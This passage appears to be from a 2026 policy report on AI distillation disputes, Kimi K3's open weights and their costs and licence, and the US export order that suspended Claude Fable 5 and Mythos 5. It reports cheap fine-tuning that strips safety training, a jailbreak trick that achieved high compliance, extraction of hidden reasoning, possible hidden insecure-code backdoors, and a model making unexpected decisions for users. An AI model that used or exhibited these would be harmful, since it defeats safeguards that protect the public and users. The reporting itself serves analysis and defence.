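The American companies' clearest complaint is breach of contract. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all concluded that the campaigns violated their terms of service. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, and a company that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms. Enforcing an American judgment in China would also be difficult. Using stolen cards and login details is a crime regardless of what anyone does with the answers.

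Copyright is a weaker claim because it protects particular wording, not an ability to solve problems. The US Copyright Office also holds that purely machine-written text has no human author and so gets no copyright, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. The companies are in an awkward position because authors make a similar complaint about them. *distilling the arguments down* recalls the 2025 404 Media headline "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us".

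Trade-secret law may offer more, at least for hidden reasoning. The owner has to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the other side has to get it by improper means, such as misrepresentation. Answers that a company sells to anyone are hardly secret, and American law allows reverse engineering. But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes could count as taking a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote on a public website. A company that hides its traces and can prove that someone used false accounts to extract them would have a stronger case than Compulife did. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes something close to this, in a campaign that began in July. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing hidden reasoning, without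 breaking encryption or entering a database.

### The Entity List and Congress

The Trump administration considered adding DeepSeek to the Entity List but held back before the president's meeting with Xi Jinping, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). Listings over distillation seemed certain in July, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that there had been none by 15 October. Zhou adds that David Sacks, an influential adviser on AI, had suggested that better technical defences made government action less urgent.

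Two of the companies that Anthropic accuses were already on the list for other reasons, SenseTime since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025. Being listed evidently didn't stop either of them from obtaining Claude's answers. A listing covers only exports, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was partly about whether a model's answers can count as exports. Listing DeepSeek or Alibaba would probably mainly affect their access to chips, because a listed company would find it much harder to get a licence for Nvidia's H200.

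Congress has concentrated on what the American government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A clause in the Senate's proposed defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten named developers, along with any model substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation. Neither had become law by mid-October. The Senate clause could also cover American products because, according to Interconnects, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight ones.

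## Kimi K3: free weights that need a data centre

On 27 July 2026 Moonshot AI, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, published the weights of Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and scored close to the best closed models on many tests. Anyone can download the weights, but running the model at a useful speed takes at least one server of the newest kind, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. Most people who want to use K3 therefore need a company to host it for them.

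### Fitting the weights into memory

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, each token goes to 16 of 896 experts, and only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. K3 therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as the 100-billion-parameter example in the first section, but it still needs memory for all 2.8 trillion parameters.

Moonshot publishes most of the weights in a format called MXFP4, which uses 4 bits for each weight plus an 8-bit scaling factor for each group of 32. That averages 4.25 bits per weight:

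**2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.49 TB**

The download is actually 1.56 TB, because some parts of the model use 16 bits rather than 4. The dense example takes up 50 GB at 4 bits, about a thirtieth as much. Hobbyists got LLaMA onto laptops by rounding its weights from 16 bits to 4, but K3's download size already includes that saving. Moonshot rounded the weights during the later stages of training so the model could adapt to the lost precision.

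Nvidia's B200 chip has 192 GB of memory and usually comes in servers of eight. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud*, a guide from a company that rents out chips, calculates that eight B200s fall about 25 GB short of holding the weights. Eight of the newer B300s, with 288 GB each, hold the weights and leave about 743 GB for the text of users' conversations. K3 uses fairly little memory for this text because 69 of its 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary of it instead of a record that grows with every token.

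*Kimi K3 from day zero* describes tests that Umans, a small hosting company, ran on several set-ups in the week after the release. The last column of the table gives the most text that each set-up produced. Each request had a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

| Hardware | Memory | Peak output, all users together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | 1,536 GB | Weights don't fit |
| 16 B200s | 3,072 GB | 431 tokens a second |
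| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | 907 tokens a second |
| 16 B300s | 4,608 GB | 1,163 tokens a second |
| 32 H100s | 2,560 GB | Not tested |

A good service requires more than fitting the model into memory. In one arrangement of the 16 B200s, Umans could safely run only two coding agents at a time. Lambda, another cloud company, served 32 requests at once on the same number of B200s, but each user got only about 9 tokens a second. Moonshot AI recommends 64 chips or more in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026).

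A single user can get much faster answers. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the free inference program vLLM, reports 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 chips of the B300's generation. The speed rose to 370 tokens a second when a small second model guessed several tokens ahead and K3 checked the guesses together. Umans found that the same method slowed its busy servers because checking wrong guesses used time that other customers needed.

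### Buying, renting or paying by the token

An eight-chip B300 server would cost $400,000 if we guess $50,000 for each chip and its share of the machine. It draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so it needs a room with suitable power and cooling. Renting 32 H100s at $2 per chip-hour costs $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year.

Moonshot's hosted service charges $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 per million if it has recently processed them, and $15 per million output tokens. If a programmer's coding agent reads 20 million tokens a day, nine-tenths of them repeats, and writes 1 million, the hosted service would cost about $26 a day. Renting the 32 H100s would cost $1,536 a day. A company would need nearly 60 such programmers before renting its own chips became cheaper, assuming the chips could handle the workload.

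A hosting company can come closer to breaking even. With 16 requests running at once, Umans got 552 output tokens a second from eight B300s. In an hour, the server would process 16 million tokens of input and produce about 2 million of output, for which Moonshot would charge about $79 if none of the input were repeated. To break even at that price, a host would have to keep the server full and pay no more than about $10 per chip-hour. Most of the input in coding traffic is repeated, which reduces both the host's work and the customer's bill.

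*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek, didn't price K3 as a discount substitute for American models. Demand was still high. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it was short of computing power, according to genaiassembling in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Publishing the weights let companies with their own chips meet some of that demand. On the day of the release, Willison (2026) found seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, already selling K3, most of them at Moonshot's price.

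### Ordinary server memory

Someone who can't afford data-centre chips could keep most of the weights in ordinary server memory, which costs less per gigabyte but is much slower to read. One user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page proposed a machine with 1.5 TB of second-hand memory and two old graphics chips for $6,230 to $9,150. The user had not built it but expected it to produce 3 to 6 tokens a second.

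The plan assumes that K3 has about 50 billion active parameters, but it has 104 billion. At 4.25 bits each, these take up 55 GB, and the proposed memory can deliver 300 to 340 GB a second. This limits K3 to about 6 tokens a second if all the active weights come from server memory, and the real speed would probably be half that or less. At 3 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer would take more than five minutes. K3 also reasons before it answers, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take nearly two hours.

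Other users disputed the price. One estimated that the memory alone would cost about $50,000, using the price of a newer type, and another quoted prices for the older type that add up to more than $20,000. This kind of machine could suit a patient hobbyist or someone with a few important questions and a strong need for secrecy, but it couldn't support a team of programmers.

### Smaller models on one machine

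Many people don't need a model as large as K3. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, has 1 trillion parameters and needs about 640 GB of memory, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. Eight H100s have that much and rent for $16 an hour. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model from November with 375 billion parameters, which would fit on three H100s at 4 bits per parameter. On a test of using software tools, it came close to Claude Sonnet 5 and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. However, Terra wasn't running at full effort, and neither Sonnet 5 nor Terra is its maker's strongest model.

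The extra memory seems to help most with knowledge. In *JFinBench* (2026), a set of Japanese finance exams, scores among nine open-weight models rose with total parameter count (a correlation of 0.82). But a DeepSeek model beat three different trillion-parameter models despite having about half as many parameters, so a company that wants one particular skill may find it in a much smaller model.

### The licence

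Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 License lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model, with two conditions for larger businesses. A company that sells access to AI models must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 months. Any company that uses K3 in a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to internal use or to use through Moonshot's own products and certified partners.

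A large travel website could therefore put K3 in its customer-service assistant without asking Moonshot, as long as it showed the name. A big cloud company would need an agreement with Moonshot even to put K3 in a shopping app, because the first condition depends on what else the company sells.

The licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had only the naming rule. Maffulli (2025) quoted it in *A new kind of badgeware license?* as the only change to the MIT License, a standard permissive licence for open-source software. Willison points out that Moonshot no longer calls K3's licence a modified MIT licence and consistently describes the model as "open weight" rather than open source. Older Kimi models keep their original terms, so a company that dislikes the new ones can stay with K2.6.

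Users on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page have complained that companies small enough to host K3 without an agreement can't afford the hardware. Umans is a partial counterexample, since it is self-funded and was serving K3 from the public download within a day. A business with revenue just under $20 million could also plausibly rent a few servers.

Moonshot can enforce the licence most easily against companies that openly sell access to K3, because it can see who they are. A company that fine-tunes K3 and sells the result under another name is much harder to catch. The wording is also open to dispute. *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Duan, 2025) asked whether the K2 naming rule would cover someone who used Kimi only to clean the training data for another model, and how anyone would count monthly users. Moonshot's legal position is uncertain because courts haven't settled whether copyright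 protects weights.

Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* argues that signing agreements with American companies exposes Moonshot much more to American law. If Washington barred companies from dealing with Moonshot, large American hosts could no longer get the permission they need, even though they would already have the weights. Such a ban would be harder to apply to a small host that needs no agreement.

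### How far open models trail closed ones

Moonshot's announcement says that K3's overall performance "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models on the market. But in the announcement's own table, K3 beat Fable 5 on three of nine coding tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven. One of its wins over Fable 5 was by 42.0 to 35.0 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks. Fable 5's safeguards had interfered with 35% of those tasks by handing work to a weaker model, so the gap may reflect the safeguards more than programming ability.

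K3 has also done well in tests not run by Moonshot. The paper on financial markets places it second to Fable 5 on a test of office work run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. K3 also topped WebDev Arena, where people judge web pages without knowing which model made them. But Moonshot admits to "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with the two leaders, and warns that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on the user's behalf.

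Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale of ability and measures how many months after the first American model a Chinese model reaches each level. In January 2026 it put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited the seven-month figure to Congress in April. In October 2025 Epoch AI had compared open models with closed ones, regardless of country, and found an average lag of about three months. The two results are compatible because the second comparison includes Meta's Llama models, which were among the best open models until 2024.

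The gap can be smaller for a particular skill. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint report with another House committee, describes tests that an American developer ran in September on the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. NIST, the government's standards institute, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The committees conclude that people can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

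In that example, the level of ability that anyone can now download is more troubling than the small difference between five months and six. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. A lag in months helps in judging who is ahead, but it doesn't show whether criminals can use a system to break into a bank's network.

These estimates are also biased in both directions. Developers can train for popular benchmarks, which makes a model look better than it is in ordinary work. The leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so a comparison of public models understates their lead.

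### American companies on Chinese models

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a study from Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, found that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or passed their global counterparts in ability and adoption. It profiled four Chinese model families and found that their developers favoured efficient models that customers could adapt easily. The study found it unclear whether the developers would make money.

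The joint House report, published on 20 November 2026, found that price, performance and ease of customisation had drawn American companies to Chinese models. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on China, had opened the investigation in April. Their staff questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

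IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the report's figures for Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies told the committees they had paid no Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models.

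The chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others. The committees acknowledge that Airbnb's customer data stays on American servers, and Alibaba can't switch off Airbnb's copy of the model. But Airbnb depends on Alibaba for better versions, and Moonshot's new licence shows that later versions can come with worse terms.

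The concern about hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss. A developer could train a model to write insecure code in rare circumstances, and ordinary tests might never trigger the behaviour. Buyers can't tell whether this has been done by reading the weights. American models have the same problem, but an American company is easier to sue or investigate.

The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including an American programme to build open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but they don't propose a general ban on businesses using them.

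The limit on contract work could still have a wide effect if a software company had to remove a Chinese model from its whole product to keep one government customer. It would be hard to enforce without the list of models, because developers can give a fine-tuned Qwen any name. None of this is binding. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House's review system expressly exempted released open models, and that officials were separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

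### Fine-tuning a model this size

Adjusting every weight in K3 would take about 45 TB of memory at the usual 16 bytes per weight, so it would need more than 150 B300 chips. Low-rank fine-tuning, the method hobbyists used on LLaMA, needs little more memory than running the model. Two eight-chip B300 servers would probably be enough for this, though long training examples would need more memory.

The computation for training K3 on 100 million tokens would take one H100 about 35 hours at half its peak speed and cost $70, but one H100 can't hold the model. Renting 32 of them for a day would cost $1,536, mostly for their memory. Someone without the skill to manage that many chips may be able to pay a host to do the training, since the K3 licence covers companies that sell fine-tuning as well as those that sell answers.

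Further training can improve K3 without adding parameters. *JFinBench* found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by continuing K3's training, scored 3.5 points higher than K3.

Moonshot also published some of its engineering code, including the program that spreads experts over many chips and the one that runs practice environments for the model. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 practised tasks in 51 million of these environments. Moonshot did not release its training data, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out. Rebuilding it would also take a great deal of compute. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, the main run took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would cost $21 million on H100s. That amount of compute is less than a fifth of the threshold in the Diffusion Rule,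 but K3 is well over the 2-trillion-parameter threshold in China's draft export controls.

### How long safeguards last

Developers usually make a model safer by training it, near the end, to refuse dangerous requests. This leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, and a little more training can undo the refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo much of GPT-3.5's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Even training on harmless examples weakened the safeguards somewhat. According to the House report, someone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of compute, which is consistent with the cost of renting enough chips for a day or two.

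Some people won't need to retrain a model to get round its safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, found that a common trick made DeepSeek's most secure model comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. A company that hosts a model can add separate filters and ban customers who abuse it, but someone who runs the weights privately can leave out the filters, and nobody else sees the requests.

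People have already misused Chinese open models outside laboratory tests. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to last longer than teaching a model to refuse. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, filtered material related to biological weapons out of training text and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models lost little general ability and resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the dangerous material. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

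Those models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and a larger one might relearn the material faster or work it out from ordinary biology. Filtering is also less promising as a defence against hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to fix software as to attack it. Developers have to filter the data before training begins, so the method can't make K3, or any other model already released, safer.

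## The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order: withdrawing a model whose weights never moved

In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every user in the world within hours. The order barred the company from letting foreign nationals use the models without a licence, and Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Anthropic could withdraw the models because it ran them as hosted services and had not published their weights, whereas nobody can recall Kimi K3's weights. The department lifted the order after 18 days, before any court had decided whether sending a model's answer to a foreign national counts as exporting the model.

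### A head start for defenders

Anthropic had been limiting access to its most capable models since April because it feared that criminals would use them to break into computers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic limited access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million of free use.

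Attackers and defenders of software both need to find its flaws. If the people who maintain a program get a powerful model some months before attackers have one as good, they can fix many of the flaws in time. This also helps people outside the project, because a repaired Linux kernel protects everyone who installs the update. But flaws must be fixed before anyone is protected, and by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, or roughly 180 a day since the launch. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them. It also announced that about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, were joining the project.

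The value of a head start also depends on how long it lasts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A model on the trend would have reached the same level in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, and a developer that stayed that far ahead would have reached Mythos Preview's level around August. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models.

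The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners were spending far more on searching, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. If earlier models were nearly as good at finding flaws, the restriction mattered mainly because it kept attackers from using the model that was best at writing exploits.

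In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Zhipu's open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview on exploits after only five months. Anthropic has since made selective access a regular service. In October it set up three tiers for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, with what it called its strongest safeguards so far. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has separate classifiers that block many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

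The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions. Officials were reportedly worried that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks.

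Anthropic would probably have found it much easier to block users by location than by citizenship, since it already refuses service in some countries. An Indian engineer in Seattle and the American at the next desk send their requests from the same network, and Anthropic had not collected proof of citizenship from most of its users. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

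| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce letter | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Second letter, with a list of approved organisations | Nobody | Over 100 American companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order | Nobody until the next day | The approved organisations |
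| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public, with stricter safeguards | Approved organisations |

The figure of over 100 organisations comes from *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The second letter also let foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad.

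In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that officials will get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with computing power for testing and research. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. It stops a larger number of harmless coding requests too, and these go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

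Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order, points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no hearing or appeal. The firm's description of the letter doesn't depend on taking the customer's side.

### What an "is informed" letter does

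An "is informed" letter is a private notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. It takes effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a new regulation. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

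BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the letter before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model. He also said officials had not put the letter through interagency review and didn't need to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters rather than public rules that apply to everyone.

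The letter cited two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the order covered every foreign person, including those with no link to these services, and the firm knows of no precedent for using section 744.22(b) that broadly.

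Both provisions also require an export, or a deemed export to a foreigner inside the United States, but Anthropic's customers had received neither the weights nor the source code.

### Weights, answers or access

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government could have meant to control three different things.

| What would count as the export | Fit with the regulations | Whom the control would reach |
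|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good | Anyone sent a copy, and foreign employees with access to one |
| Particular dangerous answers | Arguable | Foreign users who receive them |
| Any use of the model | Weak | Every foreign user |

A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some of the people the company would need to fix a problem with the safeguards. It would not affect ordinary customers.

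The letter named the models themselves and appeared to cover any use of them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the word "release" too far. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that someone who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received its technology, and that potential access to technology is not a release. A person using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the source code or the model's design.

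BIS had also long treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export. Mayer Brown counts three advisory opinions to that effect, all still on the agency's website, and even the AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict hosted access. The firm reads the House's Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to restrict such access. The Act is weaker evidence than the opinions, because Congress sometimes passes laws to clarify powers that an agency already has.

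The government could reply that Fable 5's answers reveal its technology because a competitor can distil them. The Harvard essay responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that machines can run but people can hardly read. Giving controlled source code to a foreign engineer in California is a deemed export, but giving the same engineer the object code is not, even though a skilled person can partly work out the source from it. The essay argues that if handing over a complete program in this form isn't a release, a model's answers aren't a release just because someone might distil them.

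This argument is limited because the exception for object code applies only to deemed exports, a point the essay doesn't discuss. A company that sends a controlled program to Delhi has exported it, whether as source code or object code. The comparison is therefore stronger for the engineer in California than for a user in India, although the user in India hasn't received a program at all. The millions of exchanges in Anthropic's complaints suggest that distillation has also become easier than recovering source code. But a student model learns to do some of what Claude does without revealing Claude's weights or how Anthropic trained Claude. Most customers aren't training a competitor, so the risk of distillation would justify a control on suspicious accounts much better than one on every foreigner.

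The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for software that is already widely available. That defence looks weak, since Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 but had not given out copies. It is also hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument, because if users never received the model, Anthropic can hardly have published it to them.

### Rozenshtein's theory about answers

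Rozenshtein's alternative is to treat the model's answer as the controlled technology. Export regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain other items, including some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for developing such a tool and sent them to someone in Moscow, Anthropic might have exported technology even though the model's weights stayed where they were. This argument would not require stretching the meaning of "release", because the user plainly receives the answer.

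The theory fits a rule against particular answers better than the order Commerce issued. Answers about French contract law aren't needed to develop any controlled item, but the letter stopped them too. It also didn't say which controlled items the models might help someone build. The Harvard essay adds that an answer Fable 5 hasn't written yet is at most something a user could obtain, which BIS has said is not a release.

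To defend the whole order on this theory, officials would have to show that Anthropic couldn't reliably filter out the controlled answers, so the only way to block them was to stop all foreign use. Rozenshtein considers this a factual question, and the two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has published no evidence against it.

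### The government's best case

In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer sets out the case for acting first. If officials believe foreigners may be about to obtain a dangerous hacking ability, the cautious course is to stop access immediately and settle the technical argument later. A slow process would be little use if attackers could exploit the weakness over a weekend.

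Officials could also defend the order's worldwide reach. Intelligence services can use front companies and accounts in other countries, so a ban on users in China and Russia would have been easy to evade. BIS gave a similar reason for making the Diffusion Rule cover nearly every country. But spies could also have evaded the worldwide order by hiring an American citizen, whom it would have allowed to keep using the models.

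A judge might also have been reluctant to intervene. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules for court review of agency decisions, so a challenger would mainly have had to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, rather than that it had misjudged the danger. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

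These arguments support a pause of a few days, with reasons to follow, better than an indefinite order without reasons. They don't show that hosted use is an export, which BIS would still have to establish. The rules published before June suggest that it isn't, except perhaps when an answer contains controlled information. BIS's November remote access rule required licences for shipping chips to data centres rather than for renting them out. Officials who doubted their power over remote access would be likely to write such a rule, though they may have had other reasons.

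The International Emergency Economic Powers Act might not have served the government much better. American sanctions on Russia under that act already cover some cloud services, but the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. It also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, according to the Harvard essay. Commerce could instead list a class of models openly, and Mayer Brown suggests using a temporary category that BIS keeps for newly controlled items. Developers would then at least know which technical features bring a model under control.

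### The Legion lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company had built its legal software on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows and that the models fell under the exemption for informational materials.

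Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, its lawyers reported in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never ruled on whether use of a hosted model is an export. The next challenge may also end without a ruling, because the government can lift an order within weeks, often before a judge has ruled, and a developer that needs its product back has good reason to negotiate rather than spend months in court.

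### Withdrawal within hours

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide because every customer depended on a service it controlled. It also suspended access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Only Anthropic had to comply for the June order to work, unlike with PGP and LLaMA, where people already had the files.

Central control also let Anthropic repair the model before bringing it back. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, every customer got the new classifier at once, and nobody could keep using the old safeguards. This is a large advantage over open weights when a hosted model has a dangerous ability that no other model has, as long as its weights remain secure.

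The withdrawal did not affect answers that users had already saved or other developers' models. If Anthropic was right about Kimi K2.7, an attacker could have switched to that model the same evening. A shutdown restricts access to an ability only until people can get it elsewhere, and open models have recently been months behind closed ones.

The suspension mostly affected people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Anthropic said it had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that their sales systems, programming tools and automated agents might use the models without managers knowing. Other Claude models still worked, so many customers could switch, but they had to check that the substitute did the job and let them meet their legal duties. Spencer Fane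 notes that an 18-day suspension is too long for contract terms that cover brief outages and may be too short for terms that let a customer end the contract.

The order also deprived cyber defenders of a tool. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had also weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Glasswing partners probably suffered little damage, since the order didn't cover Mythos Preview and Epoch AI found Mythos 5 only modestly better. A longer ban on a model that was further ahead would have hurt them much more. The approved list of 26 June also shows that American organisations get priority when Washington controls access,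 because it restored Mythos 5 to them while foreign partners waited.

Depending on one company thus meant depending on one government, and officials had other reasons to be hostile to this company. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Because the June order gave no reasons or standards, outsiders had no good way to rule out a political motive, though the earlier dispute doesn't prove there was one.

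The order also gave other developers a reason to cooperate with government review. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary review of advanced models before release, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes. That review is less voluntary if a developer that declines it can lose its product. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had also asked OpenAI by then to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

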